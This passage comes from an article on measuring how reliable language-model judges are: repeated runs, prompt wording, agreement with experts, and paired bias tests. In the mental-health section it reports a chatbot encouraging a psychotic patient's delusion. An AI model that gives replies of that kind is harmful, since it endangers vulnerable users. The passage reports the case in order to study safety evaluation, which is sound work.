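10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

The table gives the chance that the judge's more common verdict wins the vote.

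| How often the judge returns it | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

These figures are the same whether the judge's most frequent verdict is right or wrong. If a judge wrongly passes a dangerous brief on 80 percent of runs, a single run has a 20 percent chance of catching the danger, but a majority vote of five runs has only a 6 percent chance. Voting makes a judge more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on items the judge usually gets right.

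Voting also takes many runs when the decision is close. If a judge gives one of two verdicts 60 percent of the time, it takes more than 60 runs for that verdict to win the vote 95 percent of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found a similar pattern when it compared small samples of runs with the majority of all 50. A single run matched that majority 86.6 percent of the time on average, three runs about 90 percent and eleven runs 95 percent. On the 15 questions with the most variation, it took 15 runs to match the majority 90 percent of the time, and even 50 weren't enough for 95 percent. The questions were deliberately hard, with two good answers to choose from. But the result suggests that when ten runs split six to four, it is more useful to report that the judge's verdict on that item is unstable than to run it ten more times.

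Evaluators can reduce the random error in numerical scores by averaging several runs. The error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found a margin of 1.2 points for a single score. Averaging 5 runs would reduce that margin to about 0.5, and averaging 10 would reduce it to about 0.4, so most of the gain comes from the first few runs.

To estimate a rate, it is usually better to use calls on new items than on repeated runs. Suppose half of a hospital's briefs each pass on 90 percent of a judge's runs, and the other half each pass on 10 percent. With 1,000 calls, the hospital could score 1,000 briefs once or 200 briefs five times. The standard error of the estimated pass rate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the judge's true average, is 1.6 percentage points for the first plan and 3.0 for the second. Repeating a brief reduces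 only the judge's noise, while scoring a new one also reduces the uncertainty from which briefs were sampled. Repeated runs become more attractive if new briefs are expensive to produce.

An evaluator still needs some repeated runs to learn how noisy the judge is. Ayyagari recommends at least five for every published leaderboard entry and used ten. Five runs can miss inconsistent verdicts, since an item with an 80–20 split gives the same verdict in all five 33 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for ten runs. But a pilot can be small. In the first pilot, Ayyagari ran Gemini ten times on 50 comparisons and found a flip rate of 6.4 percent, fairly close to the 4.9 percent for the 5,000 comparisons in the main test. That pilot and the 80-question pilot together cost about $33.

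The runs also need to resemble real use. An evaluator should turn off response caching, since a cached response isn't a new measurement. Spreading the runs over busy and quiet hours also makes sense, because server load affects the rounding.

### What repeated calls with one prompt cannot average out

However often an evaluator repeats one prompt, the results don't show how the judge would have answered a different wording of the same question.

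*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested whether rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdict, using two judges, ten questions and two prompts meant to be equivalent. One prompt began by telling the judge that it was impartial. The other asked it to act as "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Each judge ran each prompt 20 times per question. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

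Some of those changes may be chance, because a judge that is split almost evenly can produce a different majority in its next 20 runs with the same prompt. The study doesn't report a comparison between sets of runs with the same prompt, and the step-by-step instructions changed more than the wording, so 25 percent is an uncertain estimate of the effect. Other evidence also suggests that the prompt affects scores. When Verma and colleagues told judges to start from half marks instead of full marks, the scores of weak plans moved closer to the correct ones, which more runs with the original prompt would not have achieved.

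An evaluator can separate the effects by scoring every item under several wordings, with at least two runs of each. In this invented example, a judge scores three briefs out of 10 under two wordings:

| Brief | Wording A, two runs | Mean | Wording B, two runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 9 | 8.5 | 7 and 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 and 6 | 6.0 | 5 and 5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 6 and 7 | 6.5 |

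Runs under the same wording never differ by more than one point. The average over the three briefs is 6.3 under both wordings, so the averages alone would show no effect of wording. But with a pass mark of 6, brief 2 passes only under wording A and brief 3 only under wording B.

With more items, an evaluator can estimate four variances, where a variance is a standard deviation squared:

- Between items: how much the briefs differ in their average score.
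- Between wordings: how much one wording raises or lowers all scores together.
- Between items and wordings combined: how much a change of wording affects some briefs differently from others, as with brief 3.
- Between runs: how much the score of one brief varies under one wording.

The variance between runs is the easiest to calculate. It is the variance of the repeated scores for each brief and wording, averaged across all the combinations. In the table, four of the six pairs of runs differ by one point and have a variance of 0.5, and the other two have a variance of zero, so the average is 0.33. Standard statistical software can estimate the other three variances with a regression like the one Dubois and colleagues fit to separate a judge's bias from its noise, but this would require far more than three briefs and two wordings.

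Call the four variances V(items), V(wordings), V(combined) and V(runs). With *W* wordings and *R* runs of each, the error variance in one brief's score is:

[V(wordings) + V(combined)] ÷ W + V(runs) ÷ (W × R)

Only the last term shrinks with more runs. For the average over *N* briefs, the variance is:

V(items) ÷ N + V(wordings) ÷ W + V(combined) ÷ (N × W) + V(runs) ÷ (N × W × R)

Suppose a pilot gives variances of 4 between items, 0.25 between wordings, 0.5 for the combination of item and wording, and 1 between runs. The next table shows the standard error, in points, for three ways of scoring.

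| Plan | Calls per brief | One brief | Average of 200 briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 1 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| One wording, ten runs | 10 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Five wordings, two runs each | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Running a single wording ten times barely reduces the error of the average, and even a thousand runs would leave an error of 0.87 for one brief. Spreading the same ten calls over five wordings cuts the error by almost half. These gains depend on the variances, and if the judge's scores barely change with the wording, the evaluator can use just one.

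The choice of judge is another source of error, and rerunning the same judge doesn't reveal it. *MÖVE* compared ten runs of GPT-4o-mini with the scores of three judges from different providers. For the same answer, GPT-4o-mini's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation across the three judges was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times as large. On faithfulness to the source, GPT-4o-mini gave the lowest score on 90 percent of the samples. It tended to reject an answer unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer.

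Ayyagari found the same problem with rankings. Of 15 expected orderings, such as a provider's flagship model beating its budget model, 12 held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them. A length limit cut off some answers to Arena-Hard questions, and judges may have treated these differently, so the disagreement could be smaller with complete answers.

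Averaging over wordings or judges makes sense only if each one measures what the evaluator wants to measure. If one score reflects whether the brief mentions a past bleomycin treatment and another reflects how thorough the brief is, their average measures neither. A hospital will also usually pick one judge and one wording and keep them. Any error from that choice then affects every brief it scores, and the hospital can measure that error only by comparing the scores with expert labels.

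## Comparing the judge with expert labels

Expert labels are verdicts by qualified people on the same items the judge scores. In the York paper's hypothetical hospital, anaesthetists would read the patient's record and decide whether the brief leaves out a critical item. Their time is expensive, so it is worth planning the comparison before anyone starts labelling.

### Collecting the labels

The procedure has five steps:

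1. Draw items at random from the intended use.
2. Add rare and borderline items.
3. Have at least two experts label every item without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's.
4. Set some of the labelled items aside, and don't use them while improving the judge.
5. Write down the acceptance rule before looking at the results.

The random sample should come from all the briefs, including those the judge passed. If experts check only the briefs it flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses.

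A random sample will contain few dangerous cases. If 2 percent of briefs omit a critical item, a sample of 200 will include about four such briefs. The hospital can add more by searching old records for bleomycin and similar hazards, or by taking complete briefs and deleting one critical fact from each. The correct label for an altered brief is certain, though real omissions may be harder to notice. Borderline items, such as briefs that get different verdicts when the judge is run again, show whether the judge and the experts apply the same threshold. The evaluator should record which items were added, because they make harm look more common than it is.

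Experts should give their labels before they see the judge's verdict, because they may otherwise go along with it. The evaluator should also keep each expert's original label, even if the experts later settle their disagreements by discussion, because the agreed labels alone don't show how often the experts disagreed.

The set-aside items matter because the judge that scores best on one set of labels probably owes a little of its score to luck. In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) labelled 300 app reviews as relevant to privacy and security or not. They tried 80 combinations of a model and a prompt on these reviews and used one of the two best to filter 18.6 million others. If all 80 combinations had a true accuracy of 95 percent and made their mistakes independently, the highest score on the 300 reviews would still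 be expected to be nearly 98 percent. Real combinations share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller than this, but measuring it requires fresh labels.

Evaluators should base the rule for accepting a judge on the safety claim. In the earlier example, the hospital needed a judge that catches about 96 percent of omissions and flags at most 10 percent of complete briefs. Evaluators should set the rule before seeing the results, because otherwise they can usually find some statistic on which the judge did well.

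### What 92 percent agreement can hide

Suppose experts label 200 chatbot replies and call 20 of them harmful. The judge flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 180.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Four statistics describe this table:

- Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict: (12 + 172) ÷ 200 = 92 percent.
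- Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the judge flags: 12 ÷ 20 = 60 percent.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that it doesn't flag: 172 ÷ 180 = 96 percent.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance. The judge and the experts each call 10 percent of the replies harmful. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "harmful" on 1 percent of replies (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" on 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82 percent by chance. The judge achieves 10 of the remaining 18 points, and kappa is 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56.

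Raw agreement is misleading here because nearly all of it comes from harmless replies, which are common and mostly easy to label. The judge misses 8 of the 20 harmful replies, and a judge that never flagged anything would still agree with the experts on 90 percent of the 200 replies. The next table compares four possible judges on the same replies.

| What the judge flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
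|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 harmful, 0 harmless | 92% | 0.31 | 20% | 100% |
| 12 harmful, 8 harmless | 92% | 0.56 | 60% | 96% |
| 20 harmful, 25 harmless | 87.5% | 0.55 | 100% | 86% |

The last judge has the lowest agreement with the expert labels of the four, but it is the only one with no misses. The judge that flags nothing gets a kappa of zero, but the last two judges get nearly the same kappa, because kappa combines misses and false alarms in one number.

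Kappa also depends on how common harm is. If only 2 percent of replies were harmful, a judge with the same 60 percent sensitivity and 96 percent specificity would agree with the experts on 95 percent of replies but have a kappa of 0.30. A kappa from a sample with added rare cases therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. Kappa is useful for comparing judges and experts on the same items, but a claim about harm requires sensitivity and specificity.

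### How many labels are needed

Sensitivity is calculated from the harmful items alone, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many of them there are. If a judge catches 12 of 20 harmful items, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 39 to 78 percent. If it catches 120 of 200, the interval runs from 53 to 67 percent.

To show that its judge catches more than 96 percent of omissions, the hospital needs at least 74 briefs with an omission, and the judge must catch them all. A judge that caught 96 percent of omissions would catch all 74 less than 5 percent of the time (0.96⁷⁴ = 0.049). If the acceptance rule allows one miss, the hospital needs 117 such briefs. If 2 percent of briefs have an omission, experts would have to read about 3,700 randomly sampled briefs to find 74, so the hospital should add briefs with known omissions.

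Fewer labels can be enough to decide whether a judge can replace a typical human annotator. Omar and colleagues found that their replacement test often works with about 100 items, each with at least three human labels. But 100 random briefs would contain only about two omissions, so passing this test would provide almost no evidence about the judge's sensitivity.

#### Choosing items with Metric Match

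Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, offer a way to choose which items to label when there is money for only 5 to 50 of them. It relies on scores from other language models, which are cheap:

1. The judge and several other models score every item, and the evaluator calculates how closely the judge agrees with the others.
2. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size the budget allows.
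3. It keeps the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for all the items.
4. Experts label that subset, and the judge's agreement with them is the estimate.

For example, if the judge's average correlation with the other models is 0.70 over 300 items, and three subsets give 0.52, 0.69 and 0.81, the experts label the second subset.

The researchers tested this with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings. The average error was 18.7 percent smaller than with randomly chosen subsets, and reaching the same precision took 32.5 percent fewer labels. On one medical dataset, they calculate that this would save 25 labels, or $1,042 if a label takes five minutes and an expert costs $500 an hour.

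The benefit to a single evaluator is less certain. When the researchers averaged the errors over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random choice in 84 percent of comparisons. But an evaluator normally runs it once, and in individual trials it beat random choice only 54 percent of the time. With 50 labels, its advantage in individual trials disappeared.

Metric Match also estimates correlations, so it doesn't show how many harmful items a judge misses. If 2 percent of items are harmful, a subset of 20 has a two in three chance of containing none. The method may also fail when all the models make the same mistake, since their scores can't be used to find the items that would expose it. Metric Match could help a developer discard a poor judge early, but it can't replace the 74 omissions.

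### Three attorneys and three judges

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents answer 413 questions about US law. A response counts as correct only if it satisfies every item of a yes-or-no rubric and its citations are valid. Before using a language-model judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three candidate judges mark 341 rubric items from 45 responses to 15 questions. The average kappa between pairs of attorneys was 0.644. The table compares each judge's marks with the attorneys' majority verdicts. Its last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

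| Judge | Kappa | Share it passed of the items attorneys failed | Share it failed of the items attorneys passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.715 | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.726 | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 10% | 15% |

The researchers chose GPT-5.4 as the judge and report a false positive rate of 5.6 percent and a false negative rate of 7.0 percent, both calculated as shares of all 341 items. Attorneys failed 32.3 percent of the items, so GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 17 percent of those (5.6 ÷ 32.3).

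Choosing GPT-5.4 makes sense for a benchmark because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel out, so its overall pass rate of 66.3 percent is close to the attorneys' 67.7 percent. Gemini would have been better for a safety check in which a wrong pass does more damage than a wrong fail, because it passed about half as many bad items. Gemini also had the highest kappa, but only by 0.011, a gap too small to show how much the judges differed in wrong passes.

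All three judges have a higher kappa than the attorneys, but this doesn't show that they are better than an attorney. The attorneys' kappa compares one attorney with another, while each judge's kappa compares the judge with the majority of three attorneys, which is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose each attorney is right on 90 percent of items and their mistakes are independent. Two attorneys will then agree 82 percent of the time, while a judge that is also right on 90 percent will agree with the majority 88 percent of the time. In the study, pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 87.4 percent of the time, about what one would expect if GPT-5.4 were as good as one attorney.

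A fairer comparison leaves out one expert at a time and measures how well that expert and the judge each agree with the rest. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* uses this method and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the experts. With three experts, the judge has to win against two, so it can pass while doing worse than the third.

GPT-5.4 also judged whether each response as a whole was fully correct, and it agreed with the attorneys' majority in 86.7 percent of cases, close to the attorneys' own rate of 87.9 percent. With only 45 responses, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The benchmark includes only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, so kappas may be lower on open questions of judgement.

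### Safety scores in mental health and customer service

A good average can hide a poor result on one criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot replies to people with psychosis. They turned 16 published case descriptions into messages a patient might write, collected replies from four chatbots, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies. Two people answered all 448 questions separately (kappa 0.80), then agreed on a final label wherever they had differed.

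Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with these labels had a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges did not improve on Gemini alone. The majority vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply fails to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encourages or embellishes the delusion.

The second question covers some of the most dangerous replies. One person believed that green shadows were trying to kill him and take his powers, and Llama advised him to protect himself with a "physical or metaphysical" barrier. The researchers suspect that this question is harder to judge because embellishment is more abstract than a missing referral. Reporting only the overall 0.74 would hide this weakness. The study doesn't report sensitivity, and each criterion's kappa is based on only 64 replies. The two raters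 had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. Their agreement shows that they applied the questions in the same way, but clinicians might have answered differently.

A judge that gives numbers instead of yes or no can also be consistently too generous. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) therefore checks separately whether the judge ranks responses in the same order as experts, whether its scores match theirs, and how lenient it is. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, the judge scored 50 responses on how well they were grounded in psychology. Its scores were within one point of one human rater's 74 percent of the time and another's 70 percent of the time, but they were on average 0.56 points higher than the first rater's and 0.94 points higher than the second's.

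The largest gaps can occur on the safety criteria even when a judge does well elsewhere. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations in telecoms and retail. These are some of the average scores for telecoms:

| Metric | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
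| Confirmation recall | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Irreversible action safety | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Across the three set-ups tested, human scores on the two safety metrics were 3.1 to 6.1 times the judges' scores in telecoms, and 1.06 to 1.75 times in retail. The two judges gave nearly the same safety scores, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the gap. Disagreement among the three annotators doesn't explain it, because they all gave high safety scores in telecoms and differed most on other metrics, such as the number of turns an agent needs to recover from an error.

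Singh and colleagues suspect that the rubric is ambiguous. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the safe action is to transfer the call to a person, but a judge can also interpret the transfer as a failure to finish the task. If they are right, the company needs a clearer rubric more than a better judge. They didn't rewrite the rubric to test this.

The human scores also have problems. The table's human column comes from one annotator. Another annotator's average safety recall in one set-up was 1.04, although recall as normally defined can't exceed 1. The study also compares averages over sets of conversations, so it can't show which conversations the judges got wrong. The study is good evidence that agreement on efficiency doesn't carry over to safety, but weak evidence about the size of the gap.

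### Is matching the experts enough?

There is a practical case for accepting a judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. If two anaesthetists agree on 85 percent of briefs, a hospital that demands 95 percent from a judge will reject it in favour of a person who wouldn't meet that standard either. Judges can match experts' agreement even on safety. In *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests the safety of mental health chatbots, the average chance-corrected agreement between clinicians trained on the rubric was 0.77, and judges agreed with the experts at least as well.

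#### When experts apply different standards

Comparing a judge with expert labels is much less informative when the experts hardly agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The psychiatrists differed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide, and least on those about attention-deficit disorder.

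Much of the disagreement followed a pattern. For example, when rating whether responses made the chatbot's limits clear, the third psychiatrist gave a 2 out of 5 in 163 of the 170 cases where the first gave a 4. The third said in an interview that they gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging the 4 and the 2 gives 3, which neither considered right. Recruiting more experts wouldn't fix this, because the average would then depend on how many held each view.

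The low correlations may exaggerate the disagreement, because correlation also falls when the responses are all much alike. For example, the third psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 for clear limits. But similarity among the responses can't explain the two-point gap between the psychiatrists.

A judge could easily match agreement this poor, but that wouldn't show that its scores are reliable. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Agreement was below 0.2 on seven of the eight factors in the psychiatrists' study, including both factors about potential harm. Even above 0.2, the test lets the judge lower agreement more where people agree less. By default, it allows a panel that includes the judge up to 10 percent more disagreement than an all-human panel. If human agreement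 is 0.9, disagreement is 0.1 and the judge may lower agreement by 0.01. If human agreement is 0.3, the judge may lower it by 0.07. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but a hospital shouldn't accept a less reliable judge because its experts find a hazard hard to assess.

When experts apply different standards, someone has to choose one before comparing the judge with the experts' labels. The hospital or developer could decide that a chatbot must always say it is an AI. The rubric would then contain a yes-or-no question that both psychiatrists could answer the same way. *VERA-MH* attributes part of its high agreement to narrower questions and a fixed order of steps. But a narrower question can leave out what the experts disagreed about. They may agree that the chatbot said it was an AI and still disagree about whether saying so protects a suicidal user.

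Some items have more than one reasonable verdict, even under a clear standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters must still choose one. Suppose experts think a borderline reply could fairly be called harmful or harmless, and they usually choose "harmless" when forced. A judge that sees the same ambiguity but usually chooses "harmful" will be marked wrong each time it does, and may score below a judge that makes real mistakes on clear cases. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual method selected one that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected after allowing for such items. They suggest letting raters tick every verdict they find reasonable. The evaluator then has to decide how many experts must consider "harmful" reasonable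 before an item counts as harmful, and for a severe hazard one might be enough.

#### When experts share a mistake

Experts can agree with each other and be wrong. If most anaesthetists overlook an old bleomycin treatment in a long record, they will label the brief complete, and a judge that makes the same mistake will match their labels. The judge may be likely to make it, since it learned from text written by the same profession. Fox and colleagues audited reference notes and found a material discrepancy in every one, which suggests that such mistakes are common. Disagreement can also mean that the judge is right and the experts missed something, so the evaluator should show them some of these cases again, with the evidence.

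The hospital can deliberately delete a fact from some briefs, so that the right verdict on them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It can then mix these with the other briefs and measure how many the experts and the judge each catch. If both miss the same ones, their agreement on ordinary briefs is a poor reason for confidence.

A few experts may also know something that the rest don't. Omar and colleagues' test compares the judge with a typical member of the group, so a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority. If only one anaesthetist in five recognises the bleomycin risk, a judge that always ignores it will look typical. Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group that matters. The hospital could do this for anaesthetists who specialise in cancer patients, for example.

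#### When the judge misses the severe cases

Agreement statistics usually don't measure the severity of errors either. In the example, agreement, kappa and sensitivity would be the same whether the eight harmful replies that the judge missed gave slightly outdated advice or recommended fatal doses. A second expert might also miss eight harmful replies, all of them minor, and would then match on every statistic a judge that missed eight fatal recommendations.

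A judge can be the most useful one without agreeing with the experts most often. One judge flagged all 20 harmful replies and 25 harmless ones, and it agreed with the experts less often than a judge that flagged nothing. If the hospital has someone to review 45 replies out of 200, the judge that flagged them is the best of the four.

For a safety claim, then, agreement between experts is more useful for checking whether the rubric is clear than for setting the judge's pass mark. The pass mark should be based on how much harm the hospital is willing to tolerate, with a separate limit for severe cases and enough of them to test it. Ghafouri's most dangerous category contained only 12 errors, and a judge that catches all 12 could still be missing up to 22 percent of such errors. To rule out a miss rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the hospital would need 59 severe cases, and the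 judge would have to catch every one.

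## Finding errors that repeated runs do not show

Expert labels show how often a judge is wrong, but a labelled sample is rarely large enough to show what causes the errors. A judge might pass long briefs more readily than short ones. This error would be systematic, meaning it recurs in the same direction whenever a certain feature is present. Running the judge again only reproduces it. To find it, an evaluator has to change the feature and check whether the verdict changes too, as Marioriyad and colleagues did when they swapped the dates on two texts.

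### The paired test

1. Choose a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, or an answer's length, style or language.
2. Make a second version of each item that differs only in that feature.
3. Have the judge score both versions with the same prompt and settings.
4. Count the changed verdicts in each direction.
5. Score the original items a second time, and count how many verdicts change without any edit.

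Suppose the hospital adds a paragraph of harmless general advice to 200 briefs, and 20 of the judge's verdicts change, 16 from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail. If the padding had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time (this calculation is McNemar's test). The padding therefore seems to have raised the pass rate by 6 percentage points (a net 12 of 200 briefs).

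If the 20 changes had split evenly between pass to fail and fail to pass, the pass rate would have stayed the same. If the second run of the original briefs, in the fifth step, also changes about 20 verdicts, the judge is just noisy. If it changes only 4, the padding does affect individual briefs, but the effects cancel in the average.

The test needs no expert labels, because the right verdict is the same for both versions. But this holds only if the edit changes nothing that should affect the verdict. A rewrite in a friendlier style may drop a fact, and the judge would then be right to change its verdict. The test also finds only the errors that somebody thought to look for.

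### Answer order

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues swapped the order of answers for 21 judges from nine providers. The full study included about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. They measured position bias as how far one position's share of wins was from half. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly but had a bias of 0.192, which means that one position won about 69 percent of the time, excluding ties, even though every answer appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

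Of the 16 judges given both tests, only these two had both a self-agreement above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10. Most judges did better, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004. But newer models did not always have a low bias, and GPT-5.4's was 0.083. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected the results.

A judge can favour the first answer on some items and the second on others, so its net bias can be near zero even when order affects its verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed 9 percent of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and 17 percent on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 8 and 25 percent. It ranked fifth of the 21 judges for agreement with the reference labels on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so an evaluator who had picked it for its MT-Bench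 result would have had a poor judge of correctness.

On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's verdicts 79 to 85 percent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the reason Norman and colleagues give, can't explain the whole gap, because 85 percent agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages also leave out items that people called a tie, which probably explains more of the gap.

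### Length, style and language

Length seemed to have almost no effect on the verdicts of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. However, the answers compared also differ in quality, so this isn't a paired test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added a fixed string of harmless padding to answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better. Its measure of length bias was 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and still about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

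Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as to an output's style, raised the false negative rate of common safety judges by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. In the worst case, a judge called 24 more of every 100 harmful outputs safe. If harmful outputs are rare, this would barely change overall accuracy. Outputs written to influence the judge need a separate test, because their author can keep trying changes until one works.

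*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested the effect of language by having a model translate the LLMBar pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to preserve every mistake. Four judges then compared the answers in each version. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of verdicts differed from those on the English originals, and every judge was most accurate in English, by 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Accuracy fell by much less than the share of verdicts that changed because many changes cancelled out.

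Yin also showed the judges good answers paired with their translations, where the right verdict is a tie. The judges called a tie 82 to 98 percent of the time, and when they didn't, they chose the Chinese version more often than the English one. They therefore don't seem to favour English answers. More likely, they are worse at telling good answers from bad ones in Chinese.

No bilingual reader checked the translations, and some may have changed which answer was better. Even without the 19 items that a program flagged as suspicious, 9.1 to 13.8 percent of verdicts changed. Yin doesn't report how many verdicts change when the English version is run again. Noise probably explains little of the change for one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, because Ayyagari found flip rates below 3 percent for it, while 14.2 percent of its verdicts changed in Chinese.

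Features can also interact. When the answers swapped places, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 10 percent of its verdicts on English text, but 22 percent on text that mixed the two languages. A hospital whose patients write in several languages should therefore repeat its other tests in each language.

### Contradictory preferences

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three verdicts, so at least one must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing which answer is best. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SAGE based on this idea. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. SAGE then calculates the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking,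 with ties allowed.

In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results for three of the 13 judges:

| Judge | Pairs affected by order, easy set | Pairs affected by order, hard set | Fewest changes out of 30, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 6.7 |
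| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 8.9 |

The last column mostly counts changes needed because of order effects, not circular preferences, since every pair affected by order needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 percent of 15 pairs is 3.75, which leaves only about 0.3 of the 4.1 changes for other contradictions. For GPT-5-Chat, it leaves about 0.2. The judges also ran at their default temperature, so some of the apparent order effects are random noise.

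The order effects fell by 16 percent when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair. Feng, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair.

A test like this can give good reason to reject a judge, but passing it proves little, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself. Still, the less consistent of the 13 judges tended to make more errors on LLMBar's adversarial questions, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so SAGE can be used to narrow down the candidates before experts label anything.

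### When the definition of "safe" changes

Evaluators can also reverse the paired test by changing something that should matter and counting the verdicts that stay the same. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) did this with the safety definition in the prompt in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They had 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety, assess requests that users might send to a chatbot. Under one new definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm.

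The new definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5 percent on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. A judge can therefore agree well with experts on an ordinary safety benchmark without using the definition in its prompt.

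The judges could apply an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with their training. When the definition made only ball sports unsafe, most classified every test item correctly. But the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15 to 45 percent wrong on requests that had nothing to do with sport but are harmful by ordinary standards. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removing all mention of safety more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the first two definitions. This suggests that the judges understood the definitions but had learned a different meaning of "safe" in training.

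The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, and the multilingual requests are internal to the AI company Cohere, so outsiders can't check them. But the test is easy to copy. For example, a hospital might forbid its patient chatbot to give any advice about doses, even correct advice. The hospital could collect replies that give correct paracetamol doses and have the judge score them with and without the rule. If the judge passes them both times, it isn't applying the rule.

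### Severity and halo in essay judges

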